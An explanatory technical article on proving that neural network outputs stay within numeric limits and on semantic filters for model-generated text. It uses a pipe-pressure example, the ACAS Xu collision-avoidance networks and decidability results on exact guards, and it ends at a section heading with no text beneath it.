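# Formal verification of output ranges and semantic filtering for machine learning models

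## What a range check and a semantic filter each test

Formal verification proves mathematically that a machine learning model meets a stated rule for every input in a stated set. The rule is often numeric, for instance that a steering angle never exceeds 30 degrees. A semantic filter estimates the meaning of each output, usually text, and passes or flags the output based on that estimate. Verification comes from chip design and safety-critical software engineering, and filtering comes largely from online content moderation. Many systems now need both because one model may set a number and write a paragraph about it.

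In an invented example, a model controls the pressure in a pipe that tolerates settings from 0 to 20 bar (1 bar is roughly air pressure at sea level). Every few seconds, the model reads the flow, temperature and valve positions, then produces a pressure setting and a short note to the operator. Spacecraft engineers face almost the same case. The machine learning handbook from ECSS (2024), the body behind Europe's space standards, includes the rule that an AI system controlling propulsion pipes must never suggest a pressure above their limit. If it does, the handbook prescribes a full stop.

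Suppose the model sets the pressure to 23 bar. A range check catches the error by comparing that number with the lower and upper limits. Now suppose the model sets 15 bar, which is within the limits, and the note reads "The gauge runs high today, so open the hand valve until the hissing stops." A range check can't assess this note because it contains no number to compare. To judge whether the note is safe, a person or a program has to work out what an operator would do after reading it and what would then happen to the pipe.

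### Limits on a number

A range constraint requires an output, or one number in it, to lie between stated limits. If x is the model's input and f(x) is the number it produces, the constraint is a ≤ f(x) ≤ b, and for the pipe it is 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 20. These limits are fixed. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) gives the static limits of an actuator, the motor or valve that carries out a command, as a typical example, and distinguishes them from limits that depend on the input.

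Limits in physical systems often change with the system's state. Suppose the pipe can take 20 bar when the downstream valve is open but only 8 bar when it is shut. The rule becomes a(s) ≤ f(x) ≤ b(s), where s is the state of the pipe and b(s) is 20 or 8 depending on the valve. *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a more general form from an earlier method, HardNet, which is b₁(x) ≤ A(x)f(x) ≤ b₂(x). In this form, f(x) can be a list of numbers and the matrix A(x) combines them, so a plant with two pipes could limit the difference between their pressures as well as each pressure alone.

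A moving limit has to come from another component, which can fail. ECSS describes a spacecraft approaching another object in orbit, with an image-recognition model estimating the distance to the target. A Kalman filter (a standard algorithm for tracking a quantity from noisy measurements) supplies the bounds for each estimate. If the filter drifts, the bounds drift too, and the check uses the wrong limits even though its comparison still works correctly.

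Even a correct reading of the present state may not be enough to tell whether an action is safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025), an action counts as safe only if later actions can keep the system within its constraints from then on. A setting of 18 bar might be harmless now but fail this test if the downstream valve is about to close and the pump cannot lower the pressure to 8 bar in time.

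### Proving, checking and building in

An engineer who promises that the setting will stay between 0 and 20 bar may have proved it before deployment, added a check on the model's output, or built the model so that it cannot produce a value outside that range. These methods protect against different failures.

The engineer first defines the set X of inputs that the proof must cover, with flow between 0 and 50 litres a second, temperature between 5 and 60 degrees, and each valve open or shut. The proof must then show that 0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 20 for every x in X. In *SMLE*, Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) write the general form of such a rule as Q(x) ⇒ R(f(x)), which means that whenever the input meets condition Q, the output meets condition R. The exact statement of a rule is called its specification.

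Verification tools usually receive the specification as a description of a counterexample. For the pipe, that would be an x in X with f(x) < 0 or f(x) > 20. In the annual competition for these tools, a property counts as proved when a tool shows that no counterexample can exist, and as violated when the tool finds one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An engineer can also feed the readings from a counterexample to the model and see it output 23 bar.

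*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that computes output limits instead of checking given ones. The tool finds an interval [ℓ, u] that contains every output over the stated inputs. The largest actual output must be within a chosen tolerance δ of u, and the smallest within δ of ℓ. If the tool computed [1.3, 18.9] for the pipe, that would prove that the rule of 0 to 20 holds.

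A runtime check tests each output as the model produces it, before anything uses it. In the pipe example, the two comparisons that caught 23 bar are a runtime check. Guardrails AI's *Valid Range* (2024), a small component for testing numbers in language model output, also checks each number against an inclusive minimum and maximum. Its default setting on failure is "noop", which logs the failure and takes no other action, according to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*. If a developer keeps that default, out-of-range numbers are still passed on.

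Even a range check with only two comparisons can be written incorrectly. Floating-point arithmetic, the finite-precision arithmetic of ordinary computers, has a special value called "not a number". A model can output this value after an overflow, and every less-than or greater-than comparison with it is false. A check that blocks a setting p when p < 0 or p > 20 therefore lets it through, while a check that passes p only when 0 ≤ p and p ≤ 20 blocks it.

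Building the range in means choosing a form for the model whose output cannot leave the range. For example, the last step could be f(x) = 20/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 20 for any finite number z that the rest of the model computes. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* uses a general version, in which an unconstrained function computes an output and a fixed operation moves it into the permitted set. That operation is in place during training, so the rest of the model adapts to it. A plant that clips the settings produced by an already trained model may use the same arithmetic, but it is repairing an output that has failed a check.

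Penalising violations during training is weaker than either. ECSS recommends it as good practice, with the distance to the limits added to the quantity that training minimises. The penalty makes bad settings rarer but, as *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* points out, does not rule them out, so a model trained this way still needs a proof or a check.

If the plant already has a working range check, a proof shows that the check will never fire on inputs within X. This matters because a check that fires leaves the plant without a new setting at an unplanned time. The proof gives the valve no extra protection from a setting of 23 bar, since the check already blocks that number for any model and any input. Dutta and colleagues argue for finding such errors at design time because runtime monitoring can carry significant overhead and may not allow graceful recovery. The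 pipe's check needs only two comparisons, so its overhead is trivial and the argument rests on recovery.

A plant with a proof still has good reason to keep the range check, which covers cases the proof does not. If a broken sensor reports a flow of −3 litres a second, the input is outside X and the proof doesn't apply. The proof may also assume different arithmetic from the running model. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that verification tools often treat a neural network (the kind of layered function behind most current machine learning) as if it computed with exact real numbers, although in use it runs in floating point.

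When a model has a built-in range, its output always passes the range check, which can hide a fault. If a sensor fault drives the model's inner value z up to 500, the model will still produce a setting of 20 bar, which is in range and raises no alarm. An unconstrained model might have produced a value absurd enough to notice.

### In range and still wrong

Suppose the correct pressure for the pipe's current state is 5 bar and the model sets 12. That setting passes the range check and falls within both a proven range and a built-in one, but it is still wrong, perhaps badly. ECSS lists "value incorrect" and "out of range" in separate rows of its sample table of failure modes for a function that calculates pressure.

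A tighter limit, say 4 to 6 bar in this state, could fix this, but someone would have to work out without the model that the answer is near 5. The same handbook discusses a lunar lander in which a learned model and a conventional algorithm estimate the distance to the ground in parallel, and software compares the two estimates. The designers chose the learned model because it is more precise, so the comparison has to allow the estimates to differ somewhat even when the model is right. As the limits get closer to the right answer, the check becomes a second controller, and it is harder to justify having the first.

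### Judging the note

A semantic filter passes or flags an output based on an estimate of its meaning, which can be made in several ways. A pattern filter searches the text for listed words or for matches to a regular expression, a compact description of a set of strings. An embedding filter converts the text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have nearby vectors, and compares it with the vectors of stored examples. *OneShield* (2025) describes how the toolkit NeMo Guardrails does this with users' prompts. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score each text, and the filter flags any text that scores above a threshold. A language model can also act as a judge, checking whether the output follows a written policy.

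Pattern filters also depend on an estimate, but it is made before the filter runs, when somebody assumes that a banned phrase stands for the meaning. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, treat banned phrasings as a test of form. The check itself involves no estimate, because a simple machine can read a text once, character by character, and decide with certainty whether it contains a banned phrase.

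For the operator's note, a cautious engineer might ban the word "exceed". The filter would then flag "Do not exceed 20 bar", which is good advice, and pass the note about the hand valve and the hissing. A regular expression can take some account of context, such as whether a certain second word directly follows the first, an example Amer and colleagues give. The engineer could therefore flag any note in which "bypass" appears without "closed" directly after it. This rule correctly passes "Bypass closed, hold at 5 bar", but it flags "The bypass is closed" because of the word in between. It also passes "Do not leave the bypass closed", which is an instruction to open the bypass.

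Classifiers can also rely on surface features, though less visibly. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) note in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that early versions of Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, gave higher scores to comments containing words such as "Muslim" or "gay", even when the comments were harmless, because those words often appeared in abusive comments in the training data.

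### The names of the errors

A false alarm is an acceptable output that a check or filter flags, like "Do not exceed 20 bar". A miss is an unacceptable output that it lets through, like the advice about the hand valve. If a filter flags outputs that score above a threshold, lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

Both terms depend on which rule defines "acceptable". A correctly written comparison produces no false alarms and no misses if the rule is "between 0 and 20 bar", but it misses 12 bar if the rule is "the right pressure for this state". The word list likewise detects the word "exceed" without error. Amer and colleagues make the general point that enforcing a policy exactly does not show that the policy captures safety.

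A filter or check is sound if it never passes a forbidden output. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a filter that blocks every output is sound. Amer and colleagues therefore add a second property, permissiveness, which means passing every permitted output. They call a filter or check exact if it is both sound and permissive.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can settle every instance, given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes completeness as predicting every true property to be true. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists three possible verdicts, "holds", "violated" and "unknown". Under its definition, a complete method never returns "unknown" and never returns "violated" for a property that holds.

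Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. Suppose the pipe model's real settings over X run from 2 to 19 bar, and a fast method computes a range of −1 to 22. This range is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every real output and some impossible ones. The method therefore cannot confirm that the settings stay between 0 and 20, even though they do. Francobaldi and Lombardi use a conservative test of this sort, in which finding no counterexample guarantees the property but finding one is inconclusive. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) calls it a "false alarm" when a verifier rejects a model that meets its rule.

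Unsoundness in a verifier is more serious than incompleteness. When an incomplete verifier fails to prove an output range that holds, the engineer has to spend an afternoon with a slower tool. An unsound verifier can certify a controller whose outputs leave the range, and the engineer may not find out until the runtime check is triggered at the plant.

When a check or filter flags an output, the system can drop it, pass it on with a warning, clip a number to the nearest limit, ask the model to try again, or use a fixed text or a simpler controller instead. For example, the output guard in *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, can request a new answer and then recheck it.

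## Mathematical proof that a network's output stays in range

The pipe's flow and temperature vary continuously, so nobody can test every combination of readings. A proof covers every combination at once by analyzing the network's arithmetic, which is long but simple.

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum z through an activation function. Verification research has concentrated on the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. A neuron is active if its sum is positive and inactive otherwise. Each layer's output is the next layer's input: h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), then h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on, where x is the network's input, each W holds a layer's weights, and each b holds its biases. The last layer usually has no ReLU, so the network's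 output can be negative.

If we knew which neurons were active for some input, we could replace each ReLU with either "copy the sum" or "output 0", and the network would reduce to one linear formula. That formula holds for all inputs with the same pattern of active neurons. The difficulty is that a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs, a small network by current standards.

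To prove a range constraint on an input set X, a verifier has to bound the largest and smallest output over X. The bounds can be loose, as long as they stay within the limits.

### A two-neuron example

A network that computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1 satisfies the rule y ≤ 1.5. For any x, at least one of the two terms is 0 and the other is |x|, so y = |x| and its true range is 0 to 1.

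Interval propagation computes lower and upper limits for each neuron, layer by layer. It can fail to prove a true rule because it doesn't track which neurons share an input. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], and the rule is that the output never exceeds 1.5. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], ReLU turns each interval into [0, 1], and adding them gives [0, 2]. Since 2 is above 1.5, the method can't prove the rule, even though an output of 2 is impossible because x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

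A linear bound does keep it. For z between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, and 1 is below 1.5, so the rule holds.

The interval method works once the input range is split in half. For x from 0 to 1, the first neuron's output lies in [0, 1]. The second neuron receives something between −1 and 0 and outputs 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. By symmetry, the same is true for x from −1 to 0, so the whole interval satisfies the rule. Splitting requires two runs instead of one, and the number of pieces can grow quickly when a network has many inputs.

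### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that a network's output obeys a rule by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. It uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. The conditions are the network's equations, the limits on the input, and the requirement that the output break the rule.

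Without the ReLUs, the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programming, could solve this problem. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and temporarily allows some values to lie outside their limits. It repairs them one at a time, adjusting other variables so that the equations stay true. If a variable is outside its limits and no other variable can be adjusted within its own limits to bring it back, the conditions have no solution. Reluplex handles ReLUs in a similar way. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows the output variable to differ from the ReLU of the input variable.

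The equations in the paper's own worked example define the same two-neuron network as above. With x between 0 and 1, Katz and colleagues look for an output between 0.5 and 1:

1. Every variable starts at 0. The output y is below its lower limit, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two ReLU outputs, the solver raises the first of them to 0.5 as well.
3. The first ReLU's input is still 0, which doesn't match an output of 0.5, so the solver raises the input to 0.5.
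4. That input equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second ReLU now receives −0.5 and outputs 0, which is consistent, and the search ends with the solution x = 0.5, y = 0.5.

Now suppose that x runs from −1 to 1 and the solver looks for y ≥ 1.5. Repairs can't succeed because no solution exists. Once a ReLU has needed five repairs, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where that neuron is active and one where it is inactive. If the first neuron is active, then x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs 0, and y = x is at most 1. If it is inactive, then x ≤ 0 and y = −x, which is again at most 1. Both cases contradict y ≥ 1.5, which proves that y stays below 1.5. Reluplex didn't have to check all four combinations of active and inactive neurons, because the bounds on the first neuron determined the state of the second.

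Katz and colleagues often found that Reluplex needed to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs to settle the rest. On larger networks, this reduction determines whether the method is usable. They also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query. The optimiser Gurobi solved three, the SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the solvers perform on the harder task of showing that no solution exists.

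Researchers are still building on the algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) takes it to convolutional networks, the kind common in image recognition.

### Why any exact method can get stuck

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. A fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

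The argument turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network's output. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Let the network's inputs stand for the variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − q. A clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

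1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 0 if all three terms are 0 and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1. The last neuron adds up the n clauses. Its output can reach n only if some choice satisfies them all, so anyone who can find the largest output of this network can solve 3-SAT.

The inputs of a real network aren't limited to 0 and 1, though, and the original proof didn't handle this correctly. Katz and colleagues added a small sub-network to force each input close to 0 or 1. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and the result must lie between 0 and ε. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) points out that x = 2ε gives 0 and so also passes. Every other x from 0 to 1 passes as well. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is 0 only for x = 0 and x = 1. This is the two-neuron example again,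 shifted sideways and down. Katz and colleagues fixed the error slightly differently in a later version of their paper.

The other half of the proof, that a solution is quick to check, also had a flaw. Katz and colleagues proposed to guess the input and run the network on it, but they gave no limit on how many digits such an input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active. Once this pattern is fixed, the remaining conditions are linear, and linear programming can check them in polynomial time. The whole problem therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit, however many purely linear neurons the network has.

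Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In the journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), they describe hard cases whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

These results explain why every exact tool has a time limit, although they concern the worst case and many practical networks are easier to verify. A single input that anyone can run is enough to prove a violation, but it isn't known whether every range that holds has a short proof. If a tool times out on the pipe model, the engineer still doesn't know whether the range holds.

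### Sherlock and mixed-integer programming

Reluplex answers yes-or-no queries, so finding a range with it means asking again and again with different limits. The tool from Dutta and colleagues, Sherlock, computes the range directly. To find the upper limit it alternates a cheap local search with an expensive global one:

1. Choose a random input in X and compute the output.
2. Climb. Among inputs with the same active neurons the network is linear, so a linear program finds the next, higher point. Repeat until the output stops rising, and let u be the value reached.
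3. Check whether any input in X gives an output of at least u + δ, where δ is the chosen tolerance.
4. If there is one, climb again from there. If not, u + δ is a proven upper limit.

The global check is a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU, with sum s and output z, the program has a variable t, which is either 0 or 1, and four conditions: z ≥ s, z ≥ 0, z ≤ s + Mt and z ≤ M(1 − t). M is a constant larger than any value that can occur. If t = 0, the first and third conditions force z = s, and the neuron is active. If t = 1, the second and fourth force z = 0. The solver can set each t to either value, so the conditions describe the network exactly.

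The procedure raises u by at least δ each time it returns to the climb, and the output has a finite maximum, so the procedure must end. Its result is at least the true maximum and at most δ above it. In the two-neuron example, the climb starts at x = 0.3 and reaches x = 1, where y = 1. With δ = 0.001, the global check finds no output of 1.001 or more, so 1.001 is the proven upper limit.

Dutta and colleagues compared Sherlock with Reluplex on six networks that they had trained to imitate known functions of two inputs. Each tool had to find the output range for inputs between −1 and 1, and Reluplex had a time limit of one hour per network.

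| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | Sherlock | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s |
| 1 × 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s |
| 1 × 500 | 17.8 s | no result in 1 hour |
| 1 × 500 (another function) | 7.6 s | no result in 1 hour |
| 1 × 1000 | 7 min 58 s | no result in 1 hour |
| 6 × 250 | 9 min 48 s | no result in 1 hour |

Sherlock and Reluplex were also compared on randomly generated networks, 100 for each combination of settings, with a time limit of 20 minutes. For networks with two inputs and two layers of ten neurons, Sherlock finished all 100 and Reluplex finished 66. With five inputs, eight layers of ten neurons and nearly every weight non-zero, Sherlock finished 40 and Reluplex none. With ten inputs, five layers of 50 neurons and half the weights non-zero, neither tool finished any.

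The comparison is somewhat unfair to Reluplex, which had to find each range by repeated bisection, a task it wasn't designed for, although it only had to get within 0.01 while Sherlock worked to 0.001. Many of the Reluplex failures on the random networks were also program errors rather than timeouts, and the version tested was a proof of concept. Still, bisection alone is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as those in the table. The results also show that a network's size is a poor guide to difficulty, since Sherlock handled 1,500 neurons in a trained network with two inputs but failed on 250 in random networks with ten.

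The most practical test used a controller with three inputs and hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons, trained to stabilize a simulated physical system. Sherlock proved that the control signal stays between −2.68772 and 3.00263 whenever every state coordinate is between −0.5 and 0.5. The upper bound exceeds the true maximum by at most 0.001, so some state in this range produces a signal above 3.0016. The controller would therefore exceed an actuator limit of 3, but by so little that ordinary testing could easily miss it.

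Shrinking the network first can also make the integer program faster to solve. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) merges groups of neurons and gives each merged connection an interval of weights instead of a single number. The interval runs from the smallest original weight to the largest, multiplied by the number of merged neurons, which guarantees an over-approximation. Without the multiplication, the method is unsound. In the paper's example, a network outputs 2 for an input of 1, but the merged version outputs only 1 because one neuron has replaced two. In tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, keeping more neurons took longer and gave a tighter range. The range also changed noticeably with the choice of which neurons to merge, and the paper gives no rule for choosing well.

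### Proof from sampled points, and sampling without proof

A ReLU encoding does not work for networks with smooth activations. *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents DeepGO, a tool that needs no encoding. DeepGO runs the network at selected inputs and relies on a Lipschitz constant K, which guarantees that two inputs a distance d apart have outputs at most Kd apart. The norms of the weight matrices give a valid K for ReLU layers, and Ruan and colleagues also derive constants for sigmoid, hyperbolic tangent and softmax layers.

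For the two-neuron network, multiplying the sizes of the two weight matrices gives K = 2, although the true steepness is 1. The output is 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1. Between them it can rise by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it could reach at most 3, and only at x = 0. The method therefore evaluates x = 0 and finds 0. Two smaller peaks remain possible, one on each side, and the limit for each is (0 + 1)/2 + 2 × 1/2 = 1.5. The three evaluations only just prove y ≤ 1.5. More evaluations would lower the saw-toothed ceiling further, and the algorithm stops when the gap between the ceiling and the highest output found is small enough.

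For several inputs, Ruan and colleagues nest one such search inside another, with one level per input. The number of evaluations therefore grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each level needs 20 evaluations, five inputs need 20⁵, or 3.2 million. The number of neurons affects the total time only through how long each evaluation takes and how tight K is.

The guarantee also depends on K being large enough. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues optionally estimate K by taking the steepest slope among the points sampled so far and multiplying it by a factor slightly above 1. They argue that this doesn't harm convergence, because the estimate ends up above the true constant once enough points are sampled, but a real run can stop before then. If the search for the minimum of the two-neuron network has sampled only the two ends, the slope between them is 0, so the estimated K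 is also 0. The lower and upper bounds then both equal 1 and the search ends, although the true minimum is 0. Computing K from the weights prevents this error.

*A Simple Algorithm for Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Rojas, Espinoza and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) does not use K. It uses simulated annealing, a form of random search. The search proposes a random step from the current input and reflects the step back if it would leave the permitted set. It always accepts a better output, and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape local optima, though less often as the search goes on. It also records the best value found so far. The search needs no access to the weights, so it works on networks of any design.

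Rojas and colleagues prove that the search converges to the true extreme, but only as the number of steps approaches infinity. After any finite number of steps, the largest value found is an output that some input produces, so the true maximum is at least that large and may be larger. A verifier's upper bound, by contrast, is never below the true maximum but may be above it. A finite search can therefore disprove the pipe's safety rule by finding an output of 23 bar, but it can't prove that the rule holds, even if it never finds more than 19 bar.

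Three extra ReLUs are enough to add a spike of any height and width to the two-neuron network. If the spike is 0.0001 wide, 10,000 uniformly random inputs between −1 and 1 would all miss it about 61% of the time, and the outputs beside it would not reveal it. Sherlock's climb could also miss the spike, so its global check is essential.

### Linear bounds with branch and bound

Today's leading tools combine the second and third methods from the two-neuron example, computing linear bounds for the whole network and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this combination as the state of the art.

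The bounds start from lower and upper limits, l and u, on each neuron's sum z, which interval propagation can supply. If l is at least 0, the ReLU outputs z, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0, so the bound is exact in both cases. Precision is lost at unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u. For these, the upper bound is the line through (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower bound is αz for some slope α between 0 and 1. Any such α gives a sound bound, but a poor choice makes it looser. The tool α-CROWN tunes all the slopes together by gradient descent on graphics processors, as Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*.

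A verification tool propagates intervals forwards from the inputs to the output, but it propagates linear bounds backwards, as *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes. For linear bounds, it writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer and replaces each neuron there with its linear bound in terms of the layer before. It repeats this until only the inputs remain, cancelling terms at each step where possible.

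A small network from Singh and colleagues shows how far this gets. It has inputs x₁ between 0 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.7, and one of its outputs is

o = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5.

Suppose the rule is o ≤ 2. The first sum is always positive, so only the second neuron is unstable, with an input between −0.7 and 0.5. Interval propagation gives o ≤ 1.3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.3, but reaching 2.3 would require x₂ to be 0.7 in one neuron and 0.1 in the other. The linear bound on the second neuron is (5/12)(x₁ − x₂) + 3.5/12. Substituting it gives o ≤ (17/12)x₁ + (7/12)x₂ + 9.5/12, which is at most 2.05. This bound is tighter but still too high to prove the rule.

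Splitting on the unstable neuron gives two cases. If it is active, o = 2x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.7. If it is inactive, o = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is at most 1.8. Both bounds are below 2, so the rule holds, and 1.8 is the true maximum.

Branch and bound repeats this kind of split systematically. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a subproblem as a pair: a part of the input set, and a list of neurons that the tool has fixed as active or inactive. The list of subproblems starts with the whole input set and no fixed neurons, and the procedure is a loop:

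1. Take a subproblem and compute bounds for it.
2. If the bounds prove the rule there, discard the subproblem.
3. If a test input breaks the rule, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise split the subproblem in two, by cutting the input region or by fixing another neuron, and put both parts back on the list.

If the list is empty, the rule holds everywhere. Step 2 depends on the sign of one number, the smallest safety margin in the over-approximated set of outputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls this number the verifier assessment. For the rule o ≤ 2, the margin is 2 − o. The verifier assessment is −0.3 with intervals, −0.05 with linear bounds, and 0.3 and 0.2 for the two halves of the split.

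For ReLU networks, the loop must end in principle, because a network has finitely many patterns and fixing every neuron leaves a linear function. But the list can grow exponentially, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) notes, and much current work aims to choose the next neuron well or get more information from each split. Fixing a neuron adds a condition such as z ≥ 0, which ordinary bound propagation cannot use. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) incorporates the condition with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Wherever z ≥ 0, the function g is at least g − βz, so any lower bound on g − βz is also a lower bound on g in that subproblem. The tool can tune β as it tunes α, without calling a slow linear-programming solver. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses such conditions to shrink the input region. In the two-neuron example, fixing the first neuron as inactive means x ≤ 0, which halves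 the region and immediately settles the second neuron.

If time runs out, the bounds computed so far remain valid, except for possible floating-point rounding errors. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) mentions this weakness as one that current tools share. An engineer who needed a limit of 20 bar and got 20.4 still has a proven limit, and can decide whether the pipe tolerates it. Reluplex gives no bound if it is stopped halfway through a yes-or-no query.

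Singh and colleagues report that bound-propagation methods scale to networks with millions of neurons. They add that a method may prove a property of a large network but fail on a smaller one, because the propagation rule and how the network was trained matter as much as its size.

### A score limit for an aircraft

The best-known networks in this field come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 neural networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and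 the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

The first property that Katz and colleagues checked is a range constraint on one score. If the intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay low. The exact conditions on the inputs are:

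- distance to the intruder of at least 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres)
- own speed of at least 1,145 feet per second
- intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second.

The property places no special limits on the angles. For all such inputs, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1500.

Reluplex proved that the output stays within the limit for 41 of the 45 networks. It timed out on the other four, so the experiment does not show whether the limit holds for them. The 41 proofs took 394,517 seconds (about 110 hours) and about 1.5 million splits. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 47 per network, far below the 300 ReLUs in each, so the bounds must have settled most neurons without a split.

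The proofs do not cover an intruder 55,000 feet away or an aircraft flying at 1,100 feet per second. They also apply only to the weights the solver received. Another property in the same study failed on one network, which disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain the network. Retraining changes the weights, so any earlier proof about that network would have to be redone.

A proof about one output also doesn't cover how that output affects later inputs. Each piece of advice turns the aircraft, which changes the next input and sometimes selects a different network. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed this loop by working backwards from unsafe states, and found the system unsafe.

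The specification itself can be wrong. The second property in the Reluplex study has the same input conditions as the first and requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five choices. Reluplex found counterexamples to this seemingly sensible requirement in 35 of the 36 networks tested, but Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may tell an aircraft that is already turning to keep turning even when the intruder is far away.

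The two results show that a limit on one score does not determine how that score ranks against the others. Since 41 of the 45 networks passed the first property and 35 failed the second, at least 31 did both. Each of those networks provably keeps the "clear of conflict" score at or below 1500 in this region, but ranks "clear of conflict" last for at least one known input there.

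## Theorems on which output rules can be enforced without error

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so an exact tool may take impractically long, but in principle it always finishes. For some rules about text or programs, however, no algorithm can tell for every output whether it breaks the rule, even with unlimited time. Amer and colleagues work out which rules have this problem and what it means for a filter that has to enforce one.

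### The guard theorem

In their model, a generator G takes a prompt u and a random seed r and produces a string w = G(u, r). The policy is a set B of forbidden strings. The guard is a program that receives the prompt and the output and always stops with a verdict, block or pass. An exact guard, as before, has no misses and no false alarms. The generator is "full" if every finite string is its output for some prompt and seed.

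A set of strings is decidable if some algorithm always stops and correctly determines whether a given string belongs to it. The central theorem is that, for a full generator, an exact guard exists if and only if B is decidable.

An algorithm that decides B can serve as the guard. Conversely, given an exact guard, an algorithm can decide whether any string w is in B. The guard also needs a prompt, and its verdict on w is reliable only if that prompt can produce w. To find such a prompt, the algorithm runs the generator on every pair of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it produces w. This search must end because the generator is full. The algorithm then runs the guard on w with that prompt to determine whether w is in B.

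If a guard were wrong on only finitely many strings, adding a list of corrections would turn it into an algorithm that decides B. So if the policy is undecidable, every guard errs on infinitely many outputs, and a sound guard blocks infinitely many permitted ones. This holds even if the guard is itself a language model. Any randomised guard that always stops has some output on which it is wrong at least half the time.

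The theorem takes B as given. A rule such as "The note must not endanger the operator" does not define a set of strings until somebody specifies which strings violate it, and that choice can determine whether the rule is enforceable without error.

### Decidable rules and arithmetic truth

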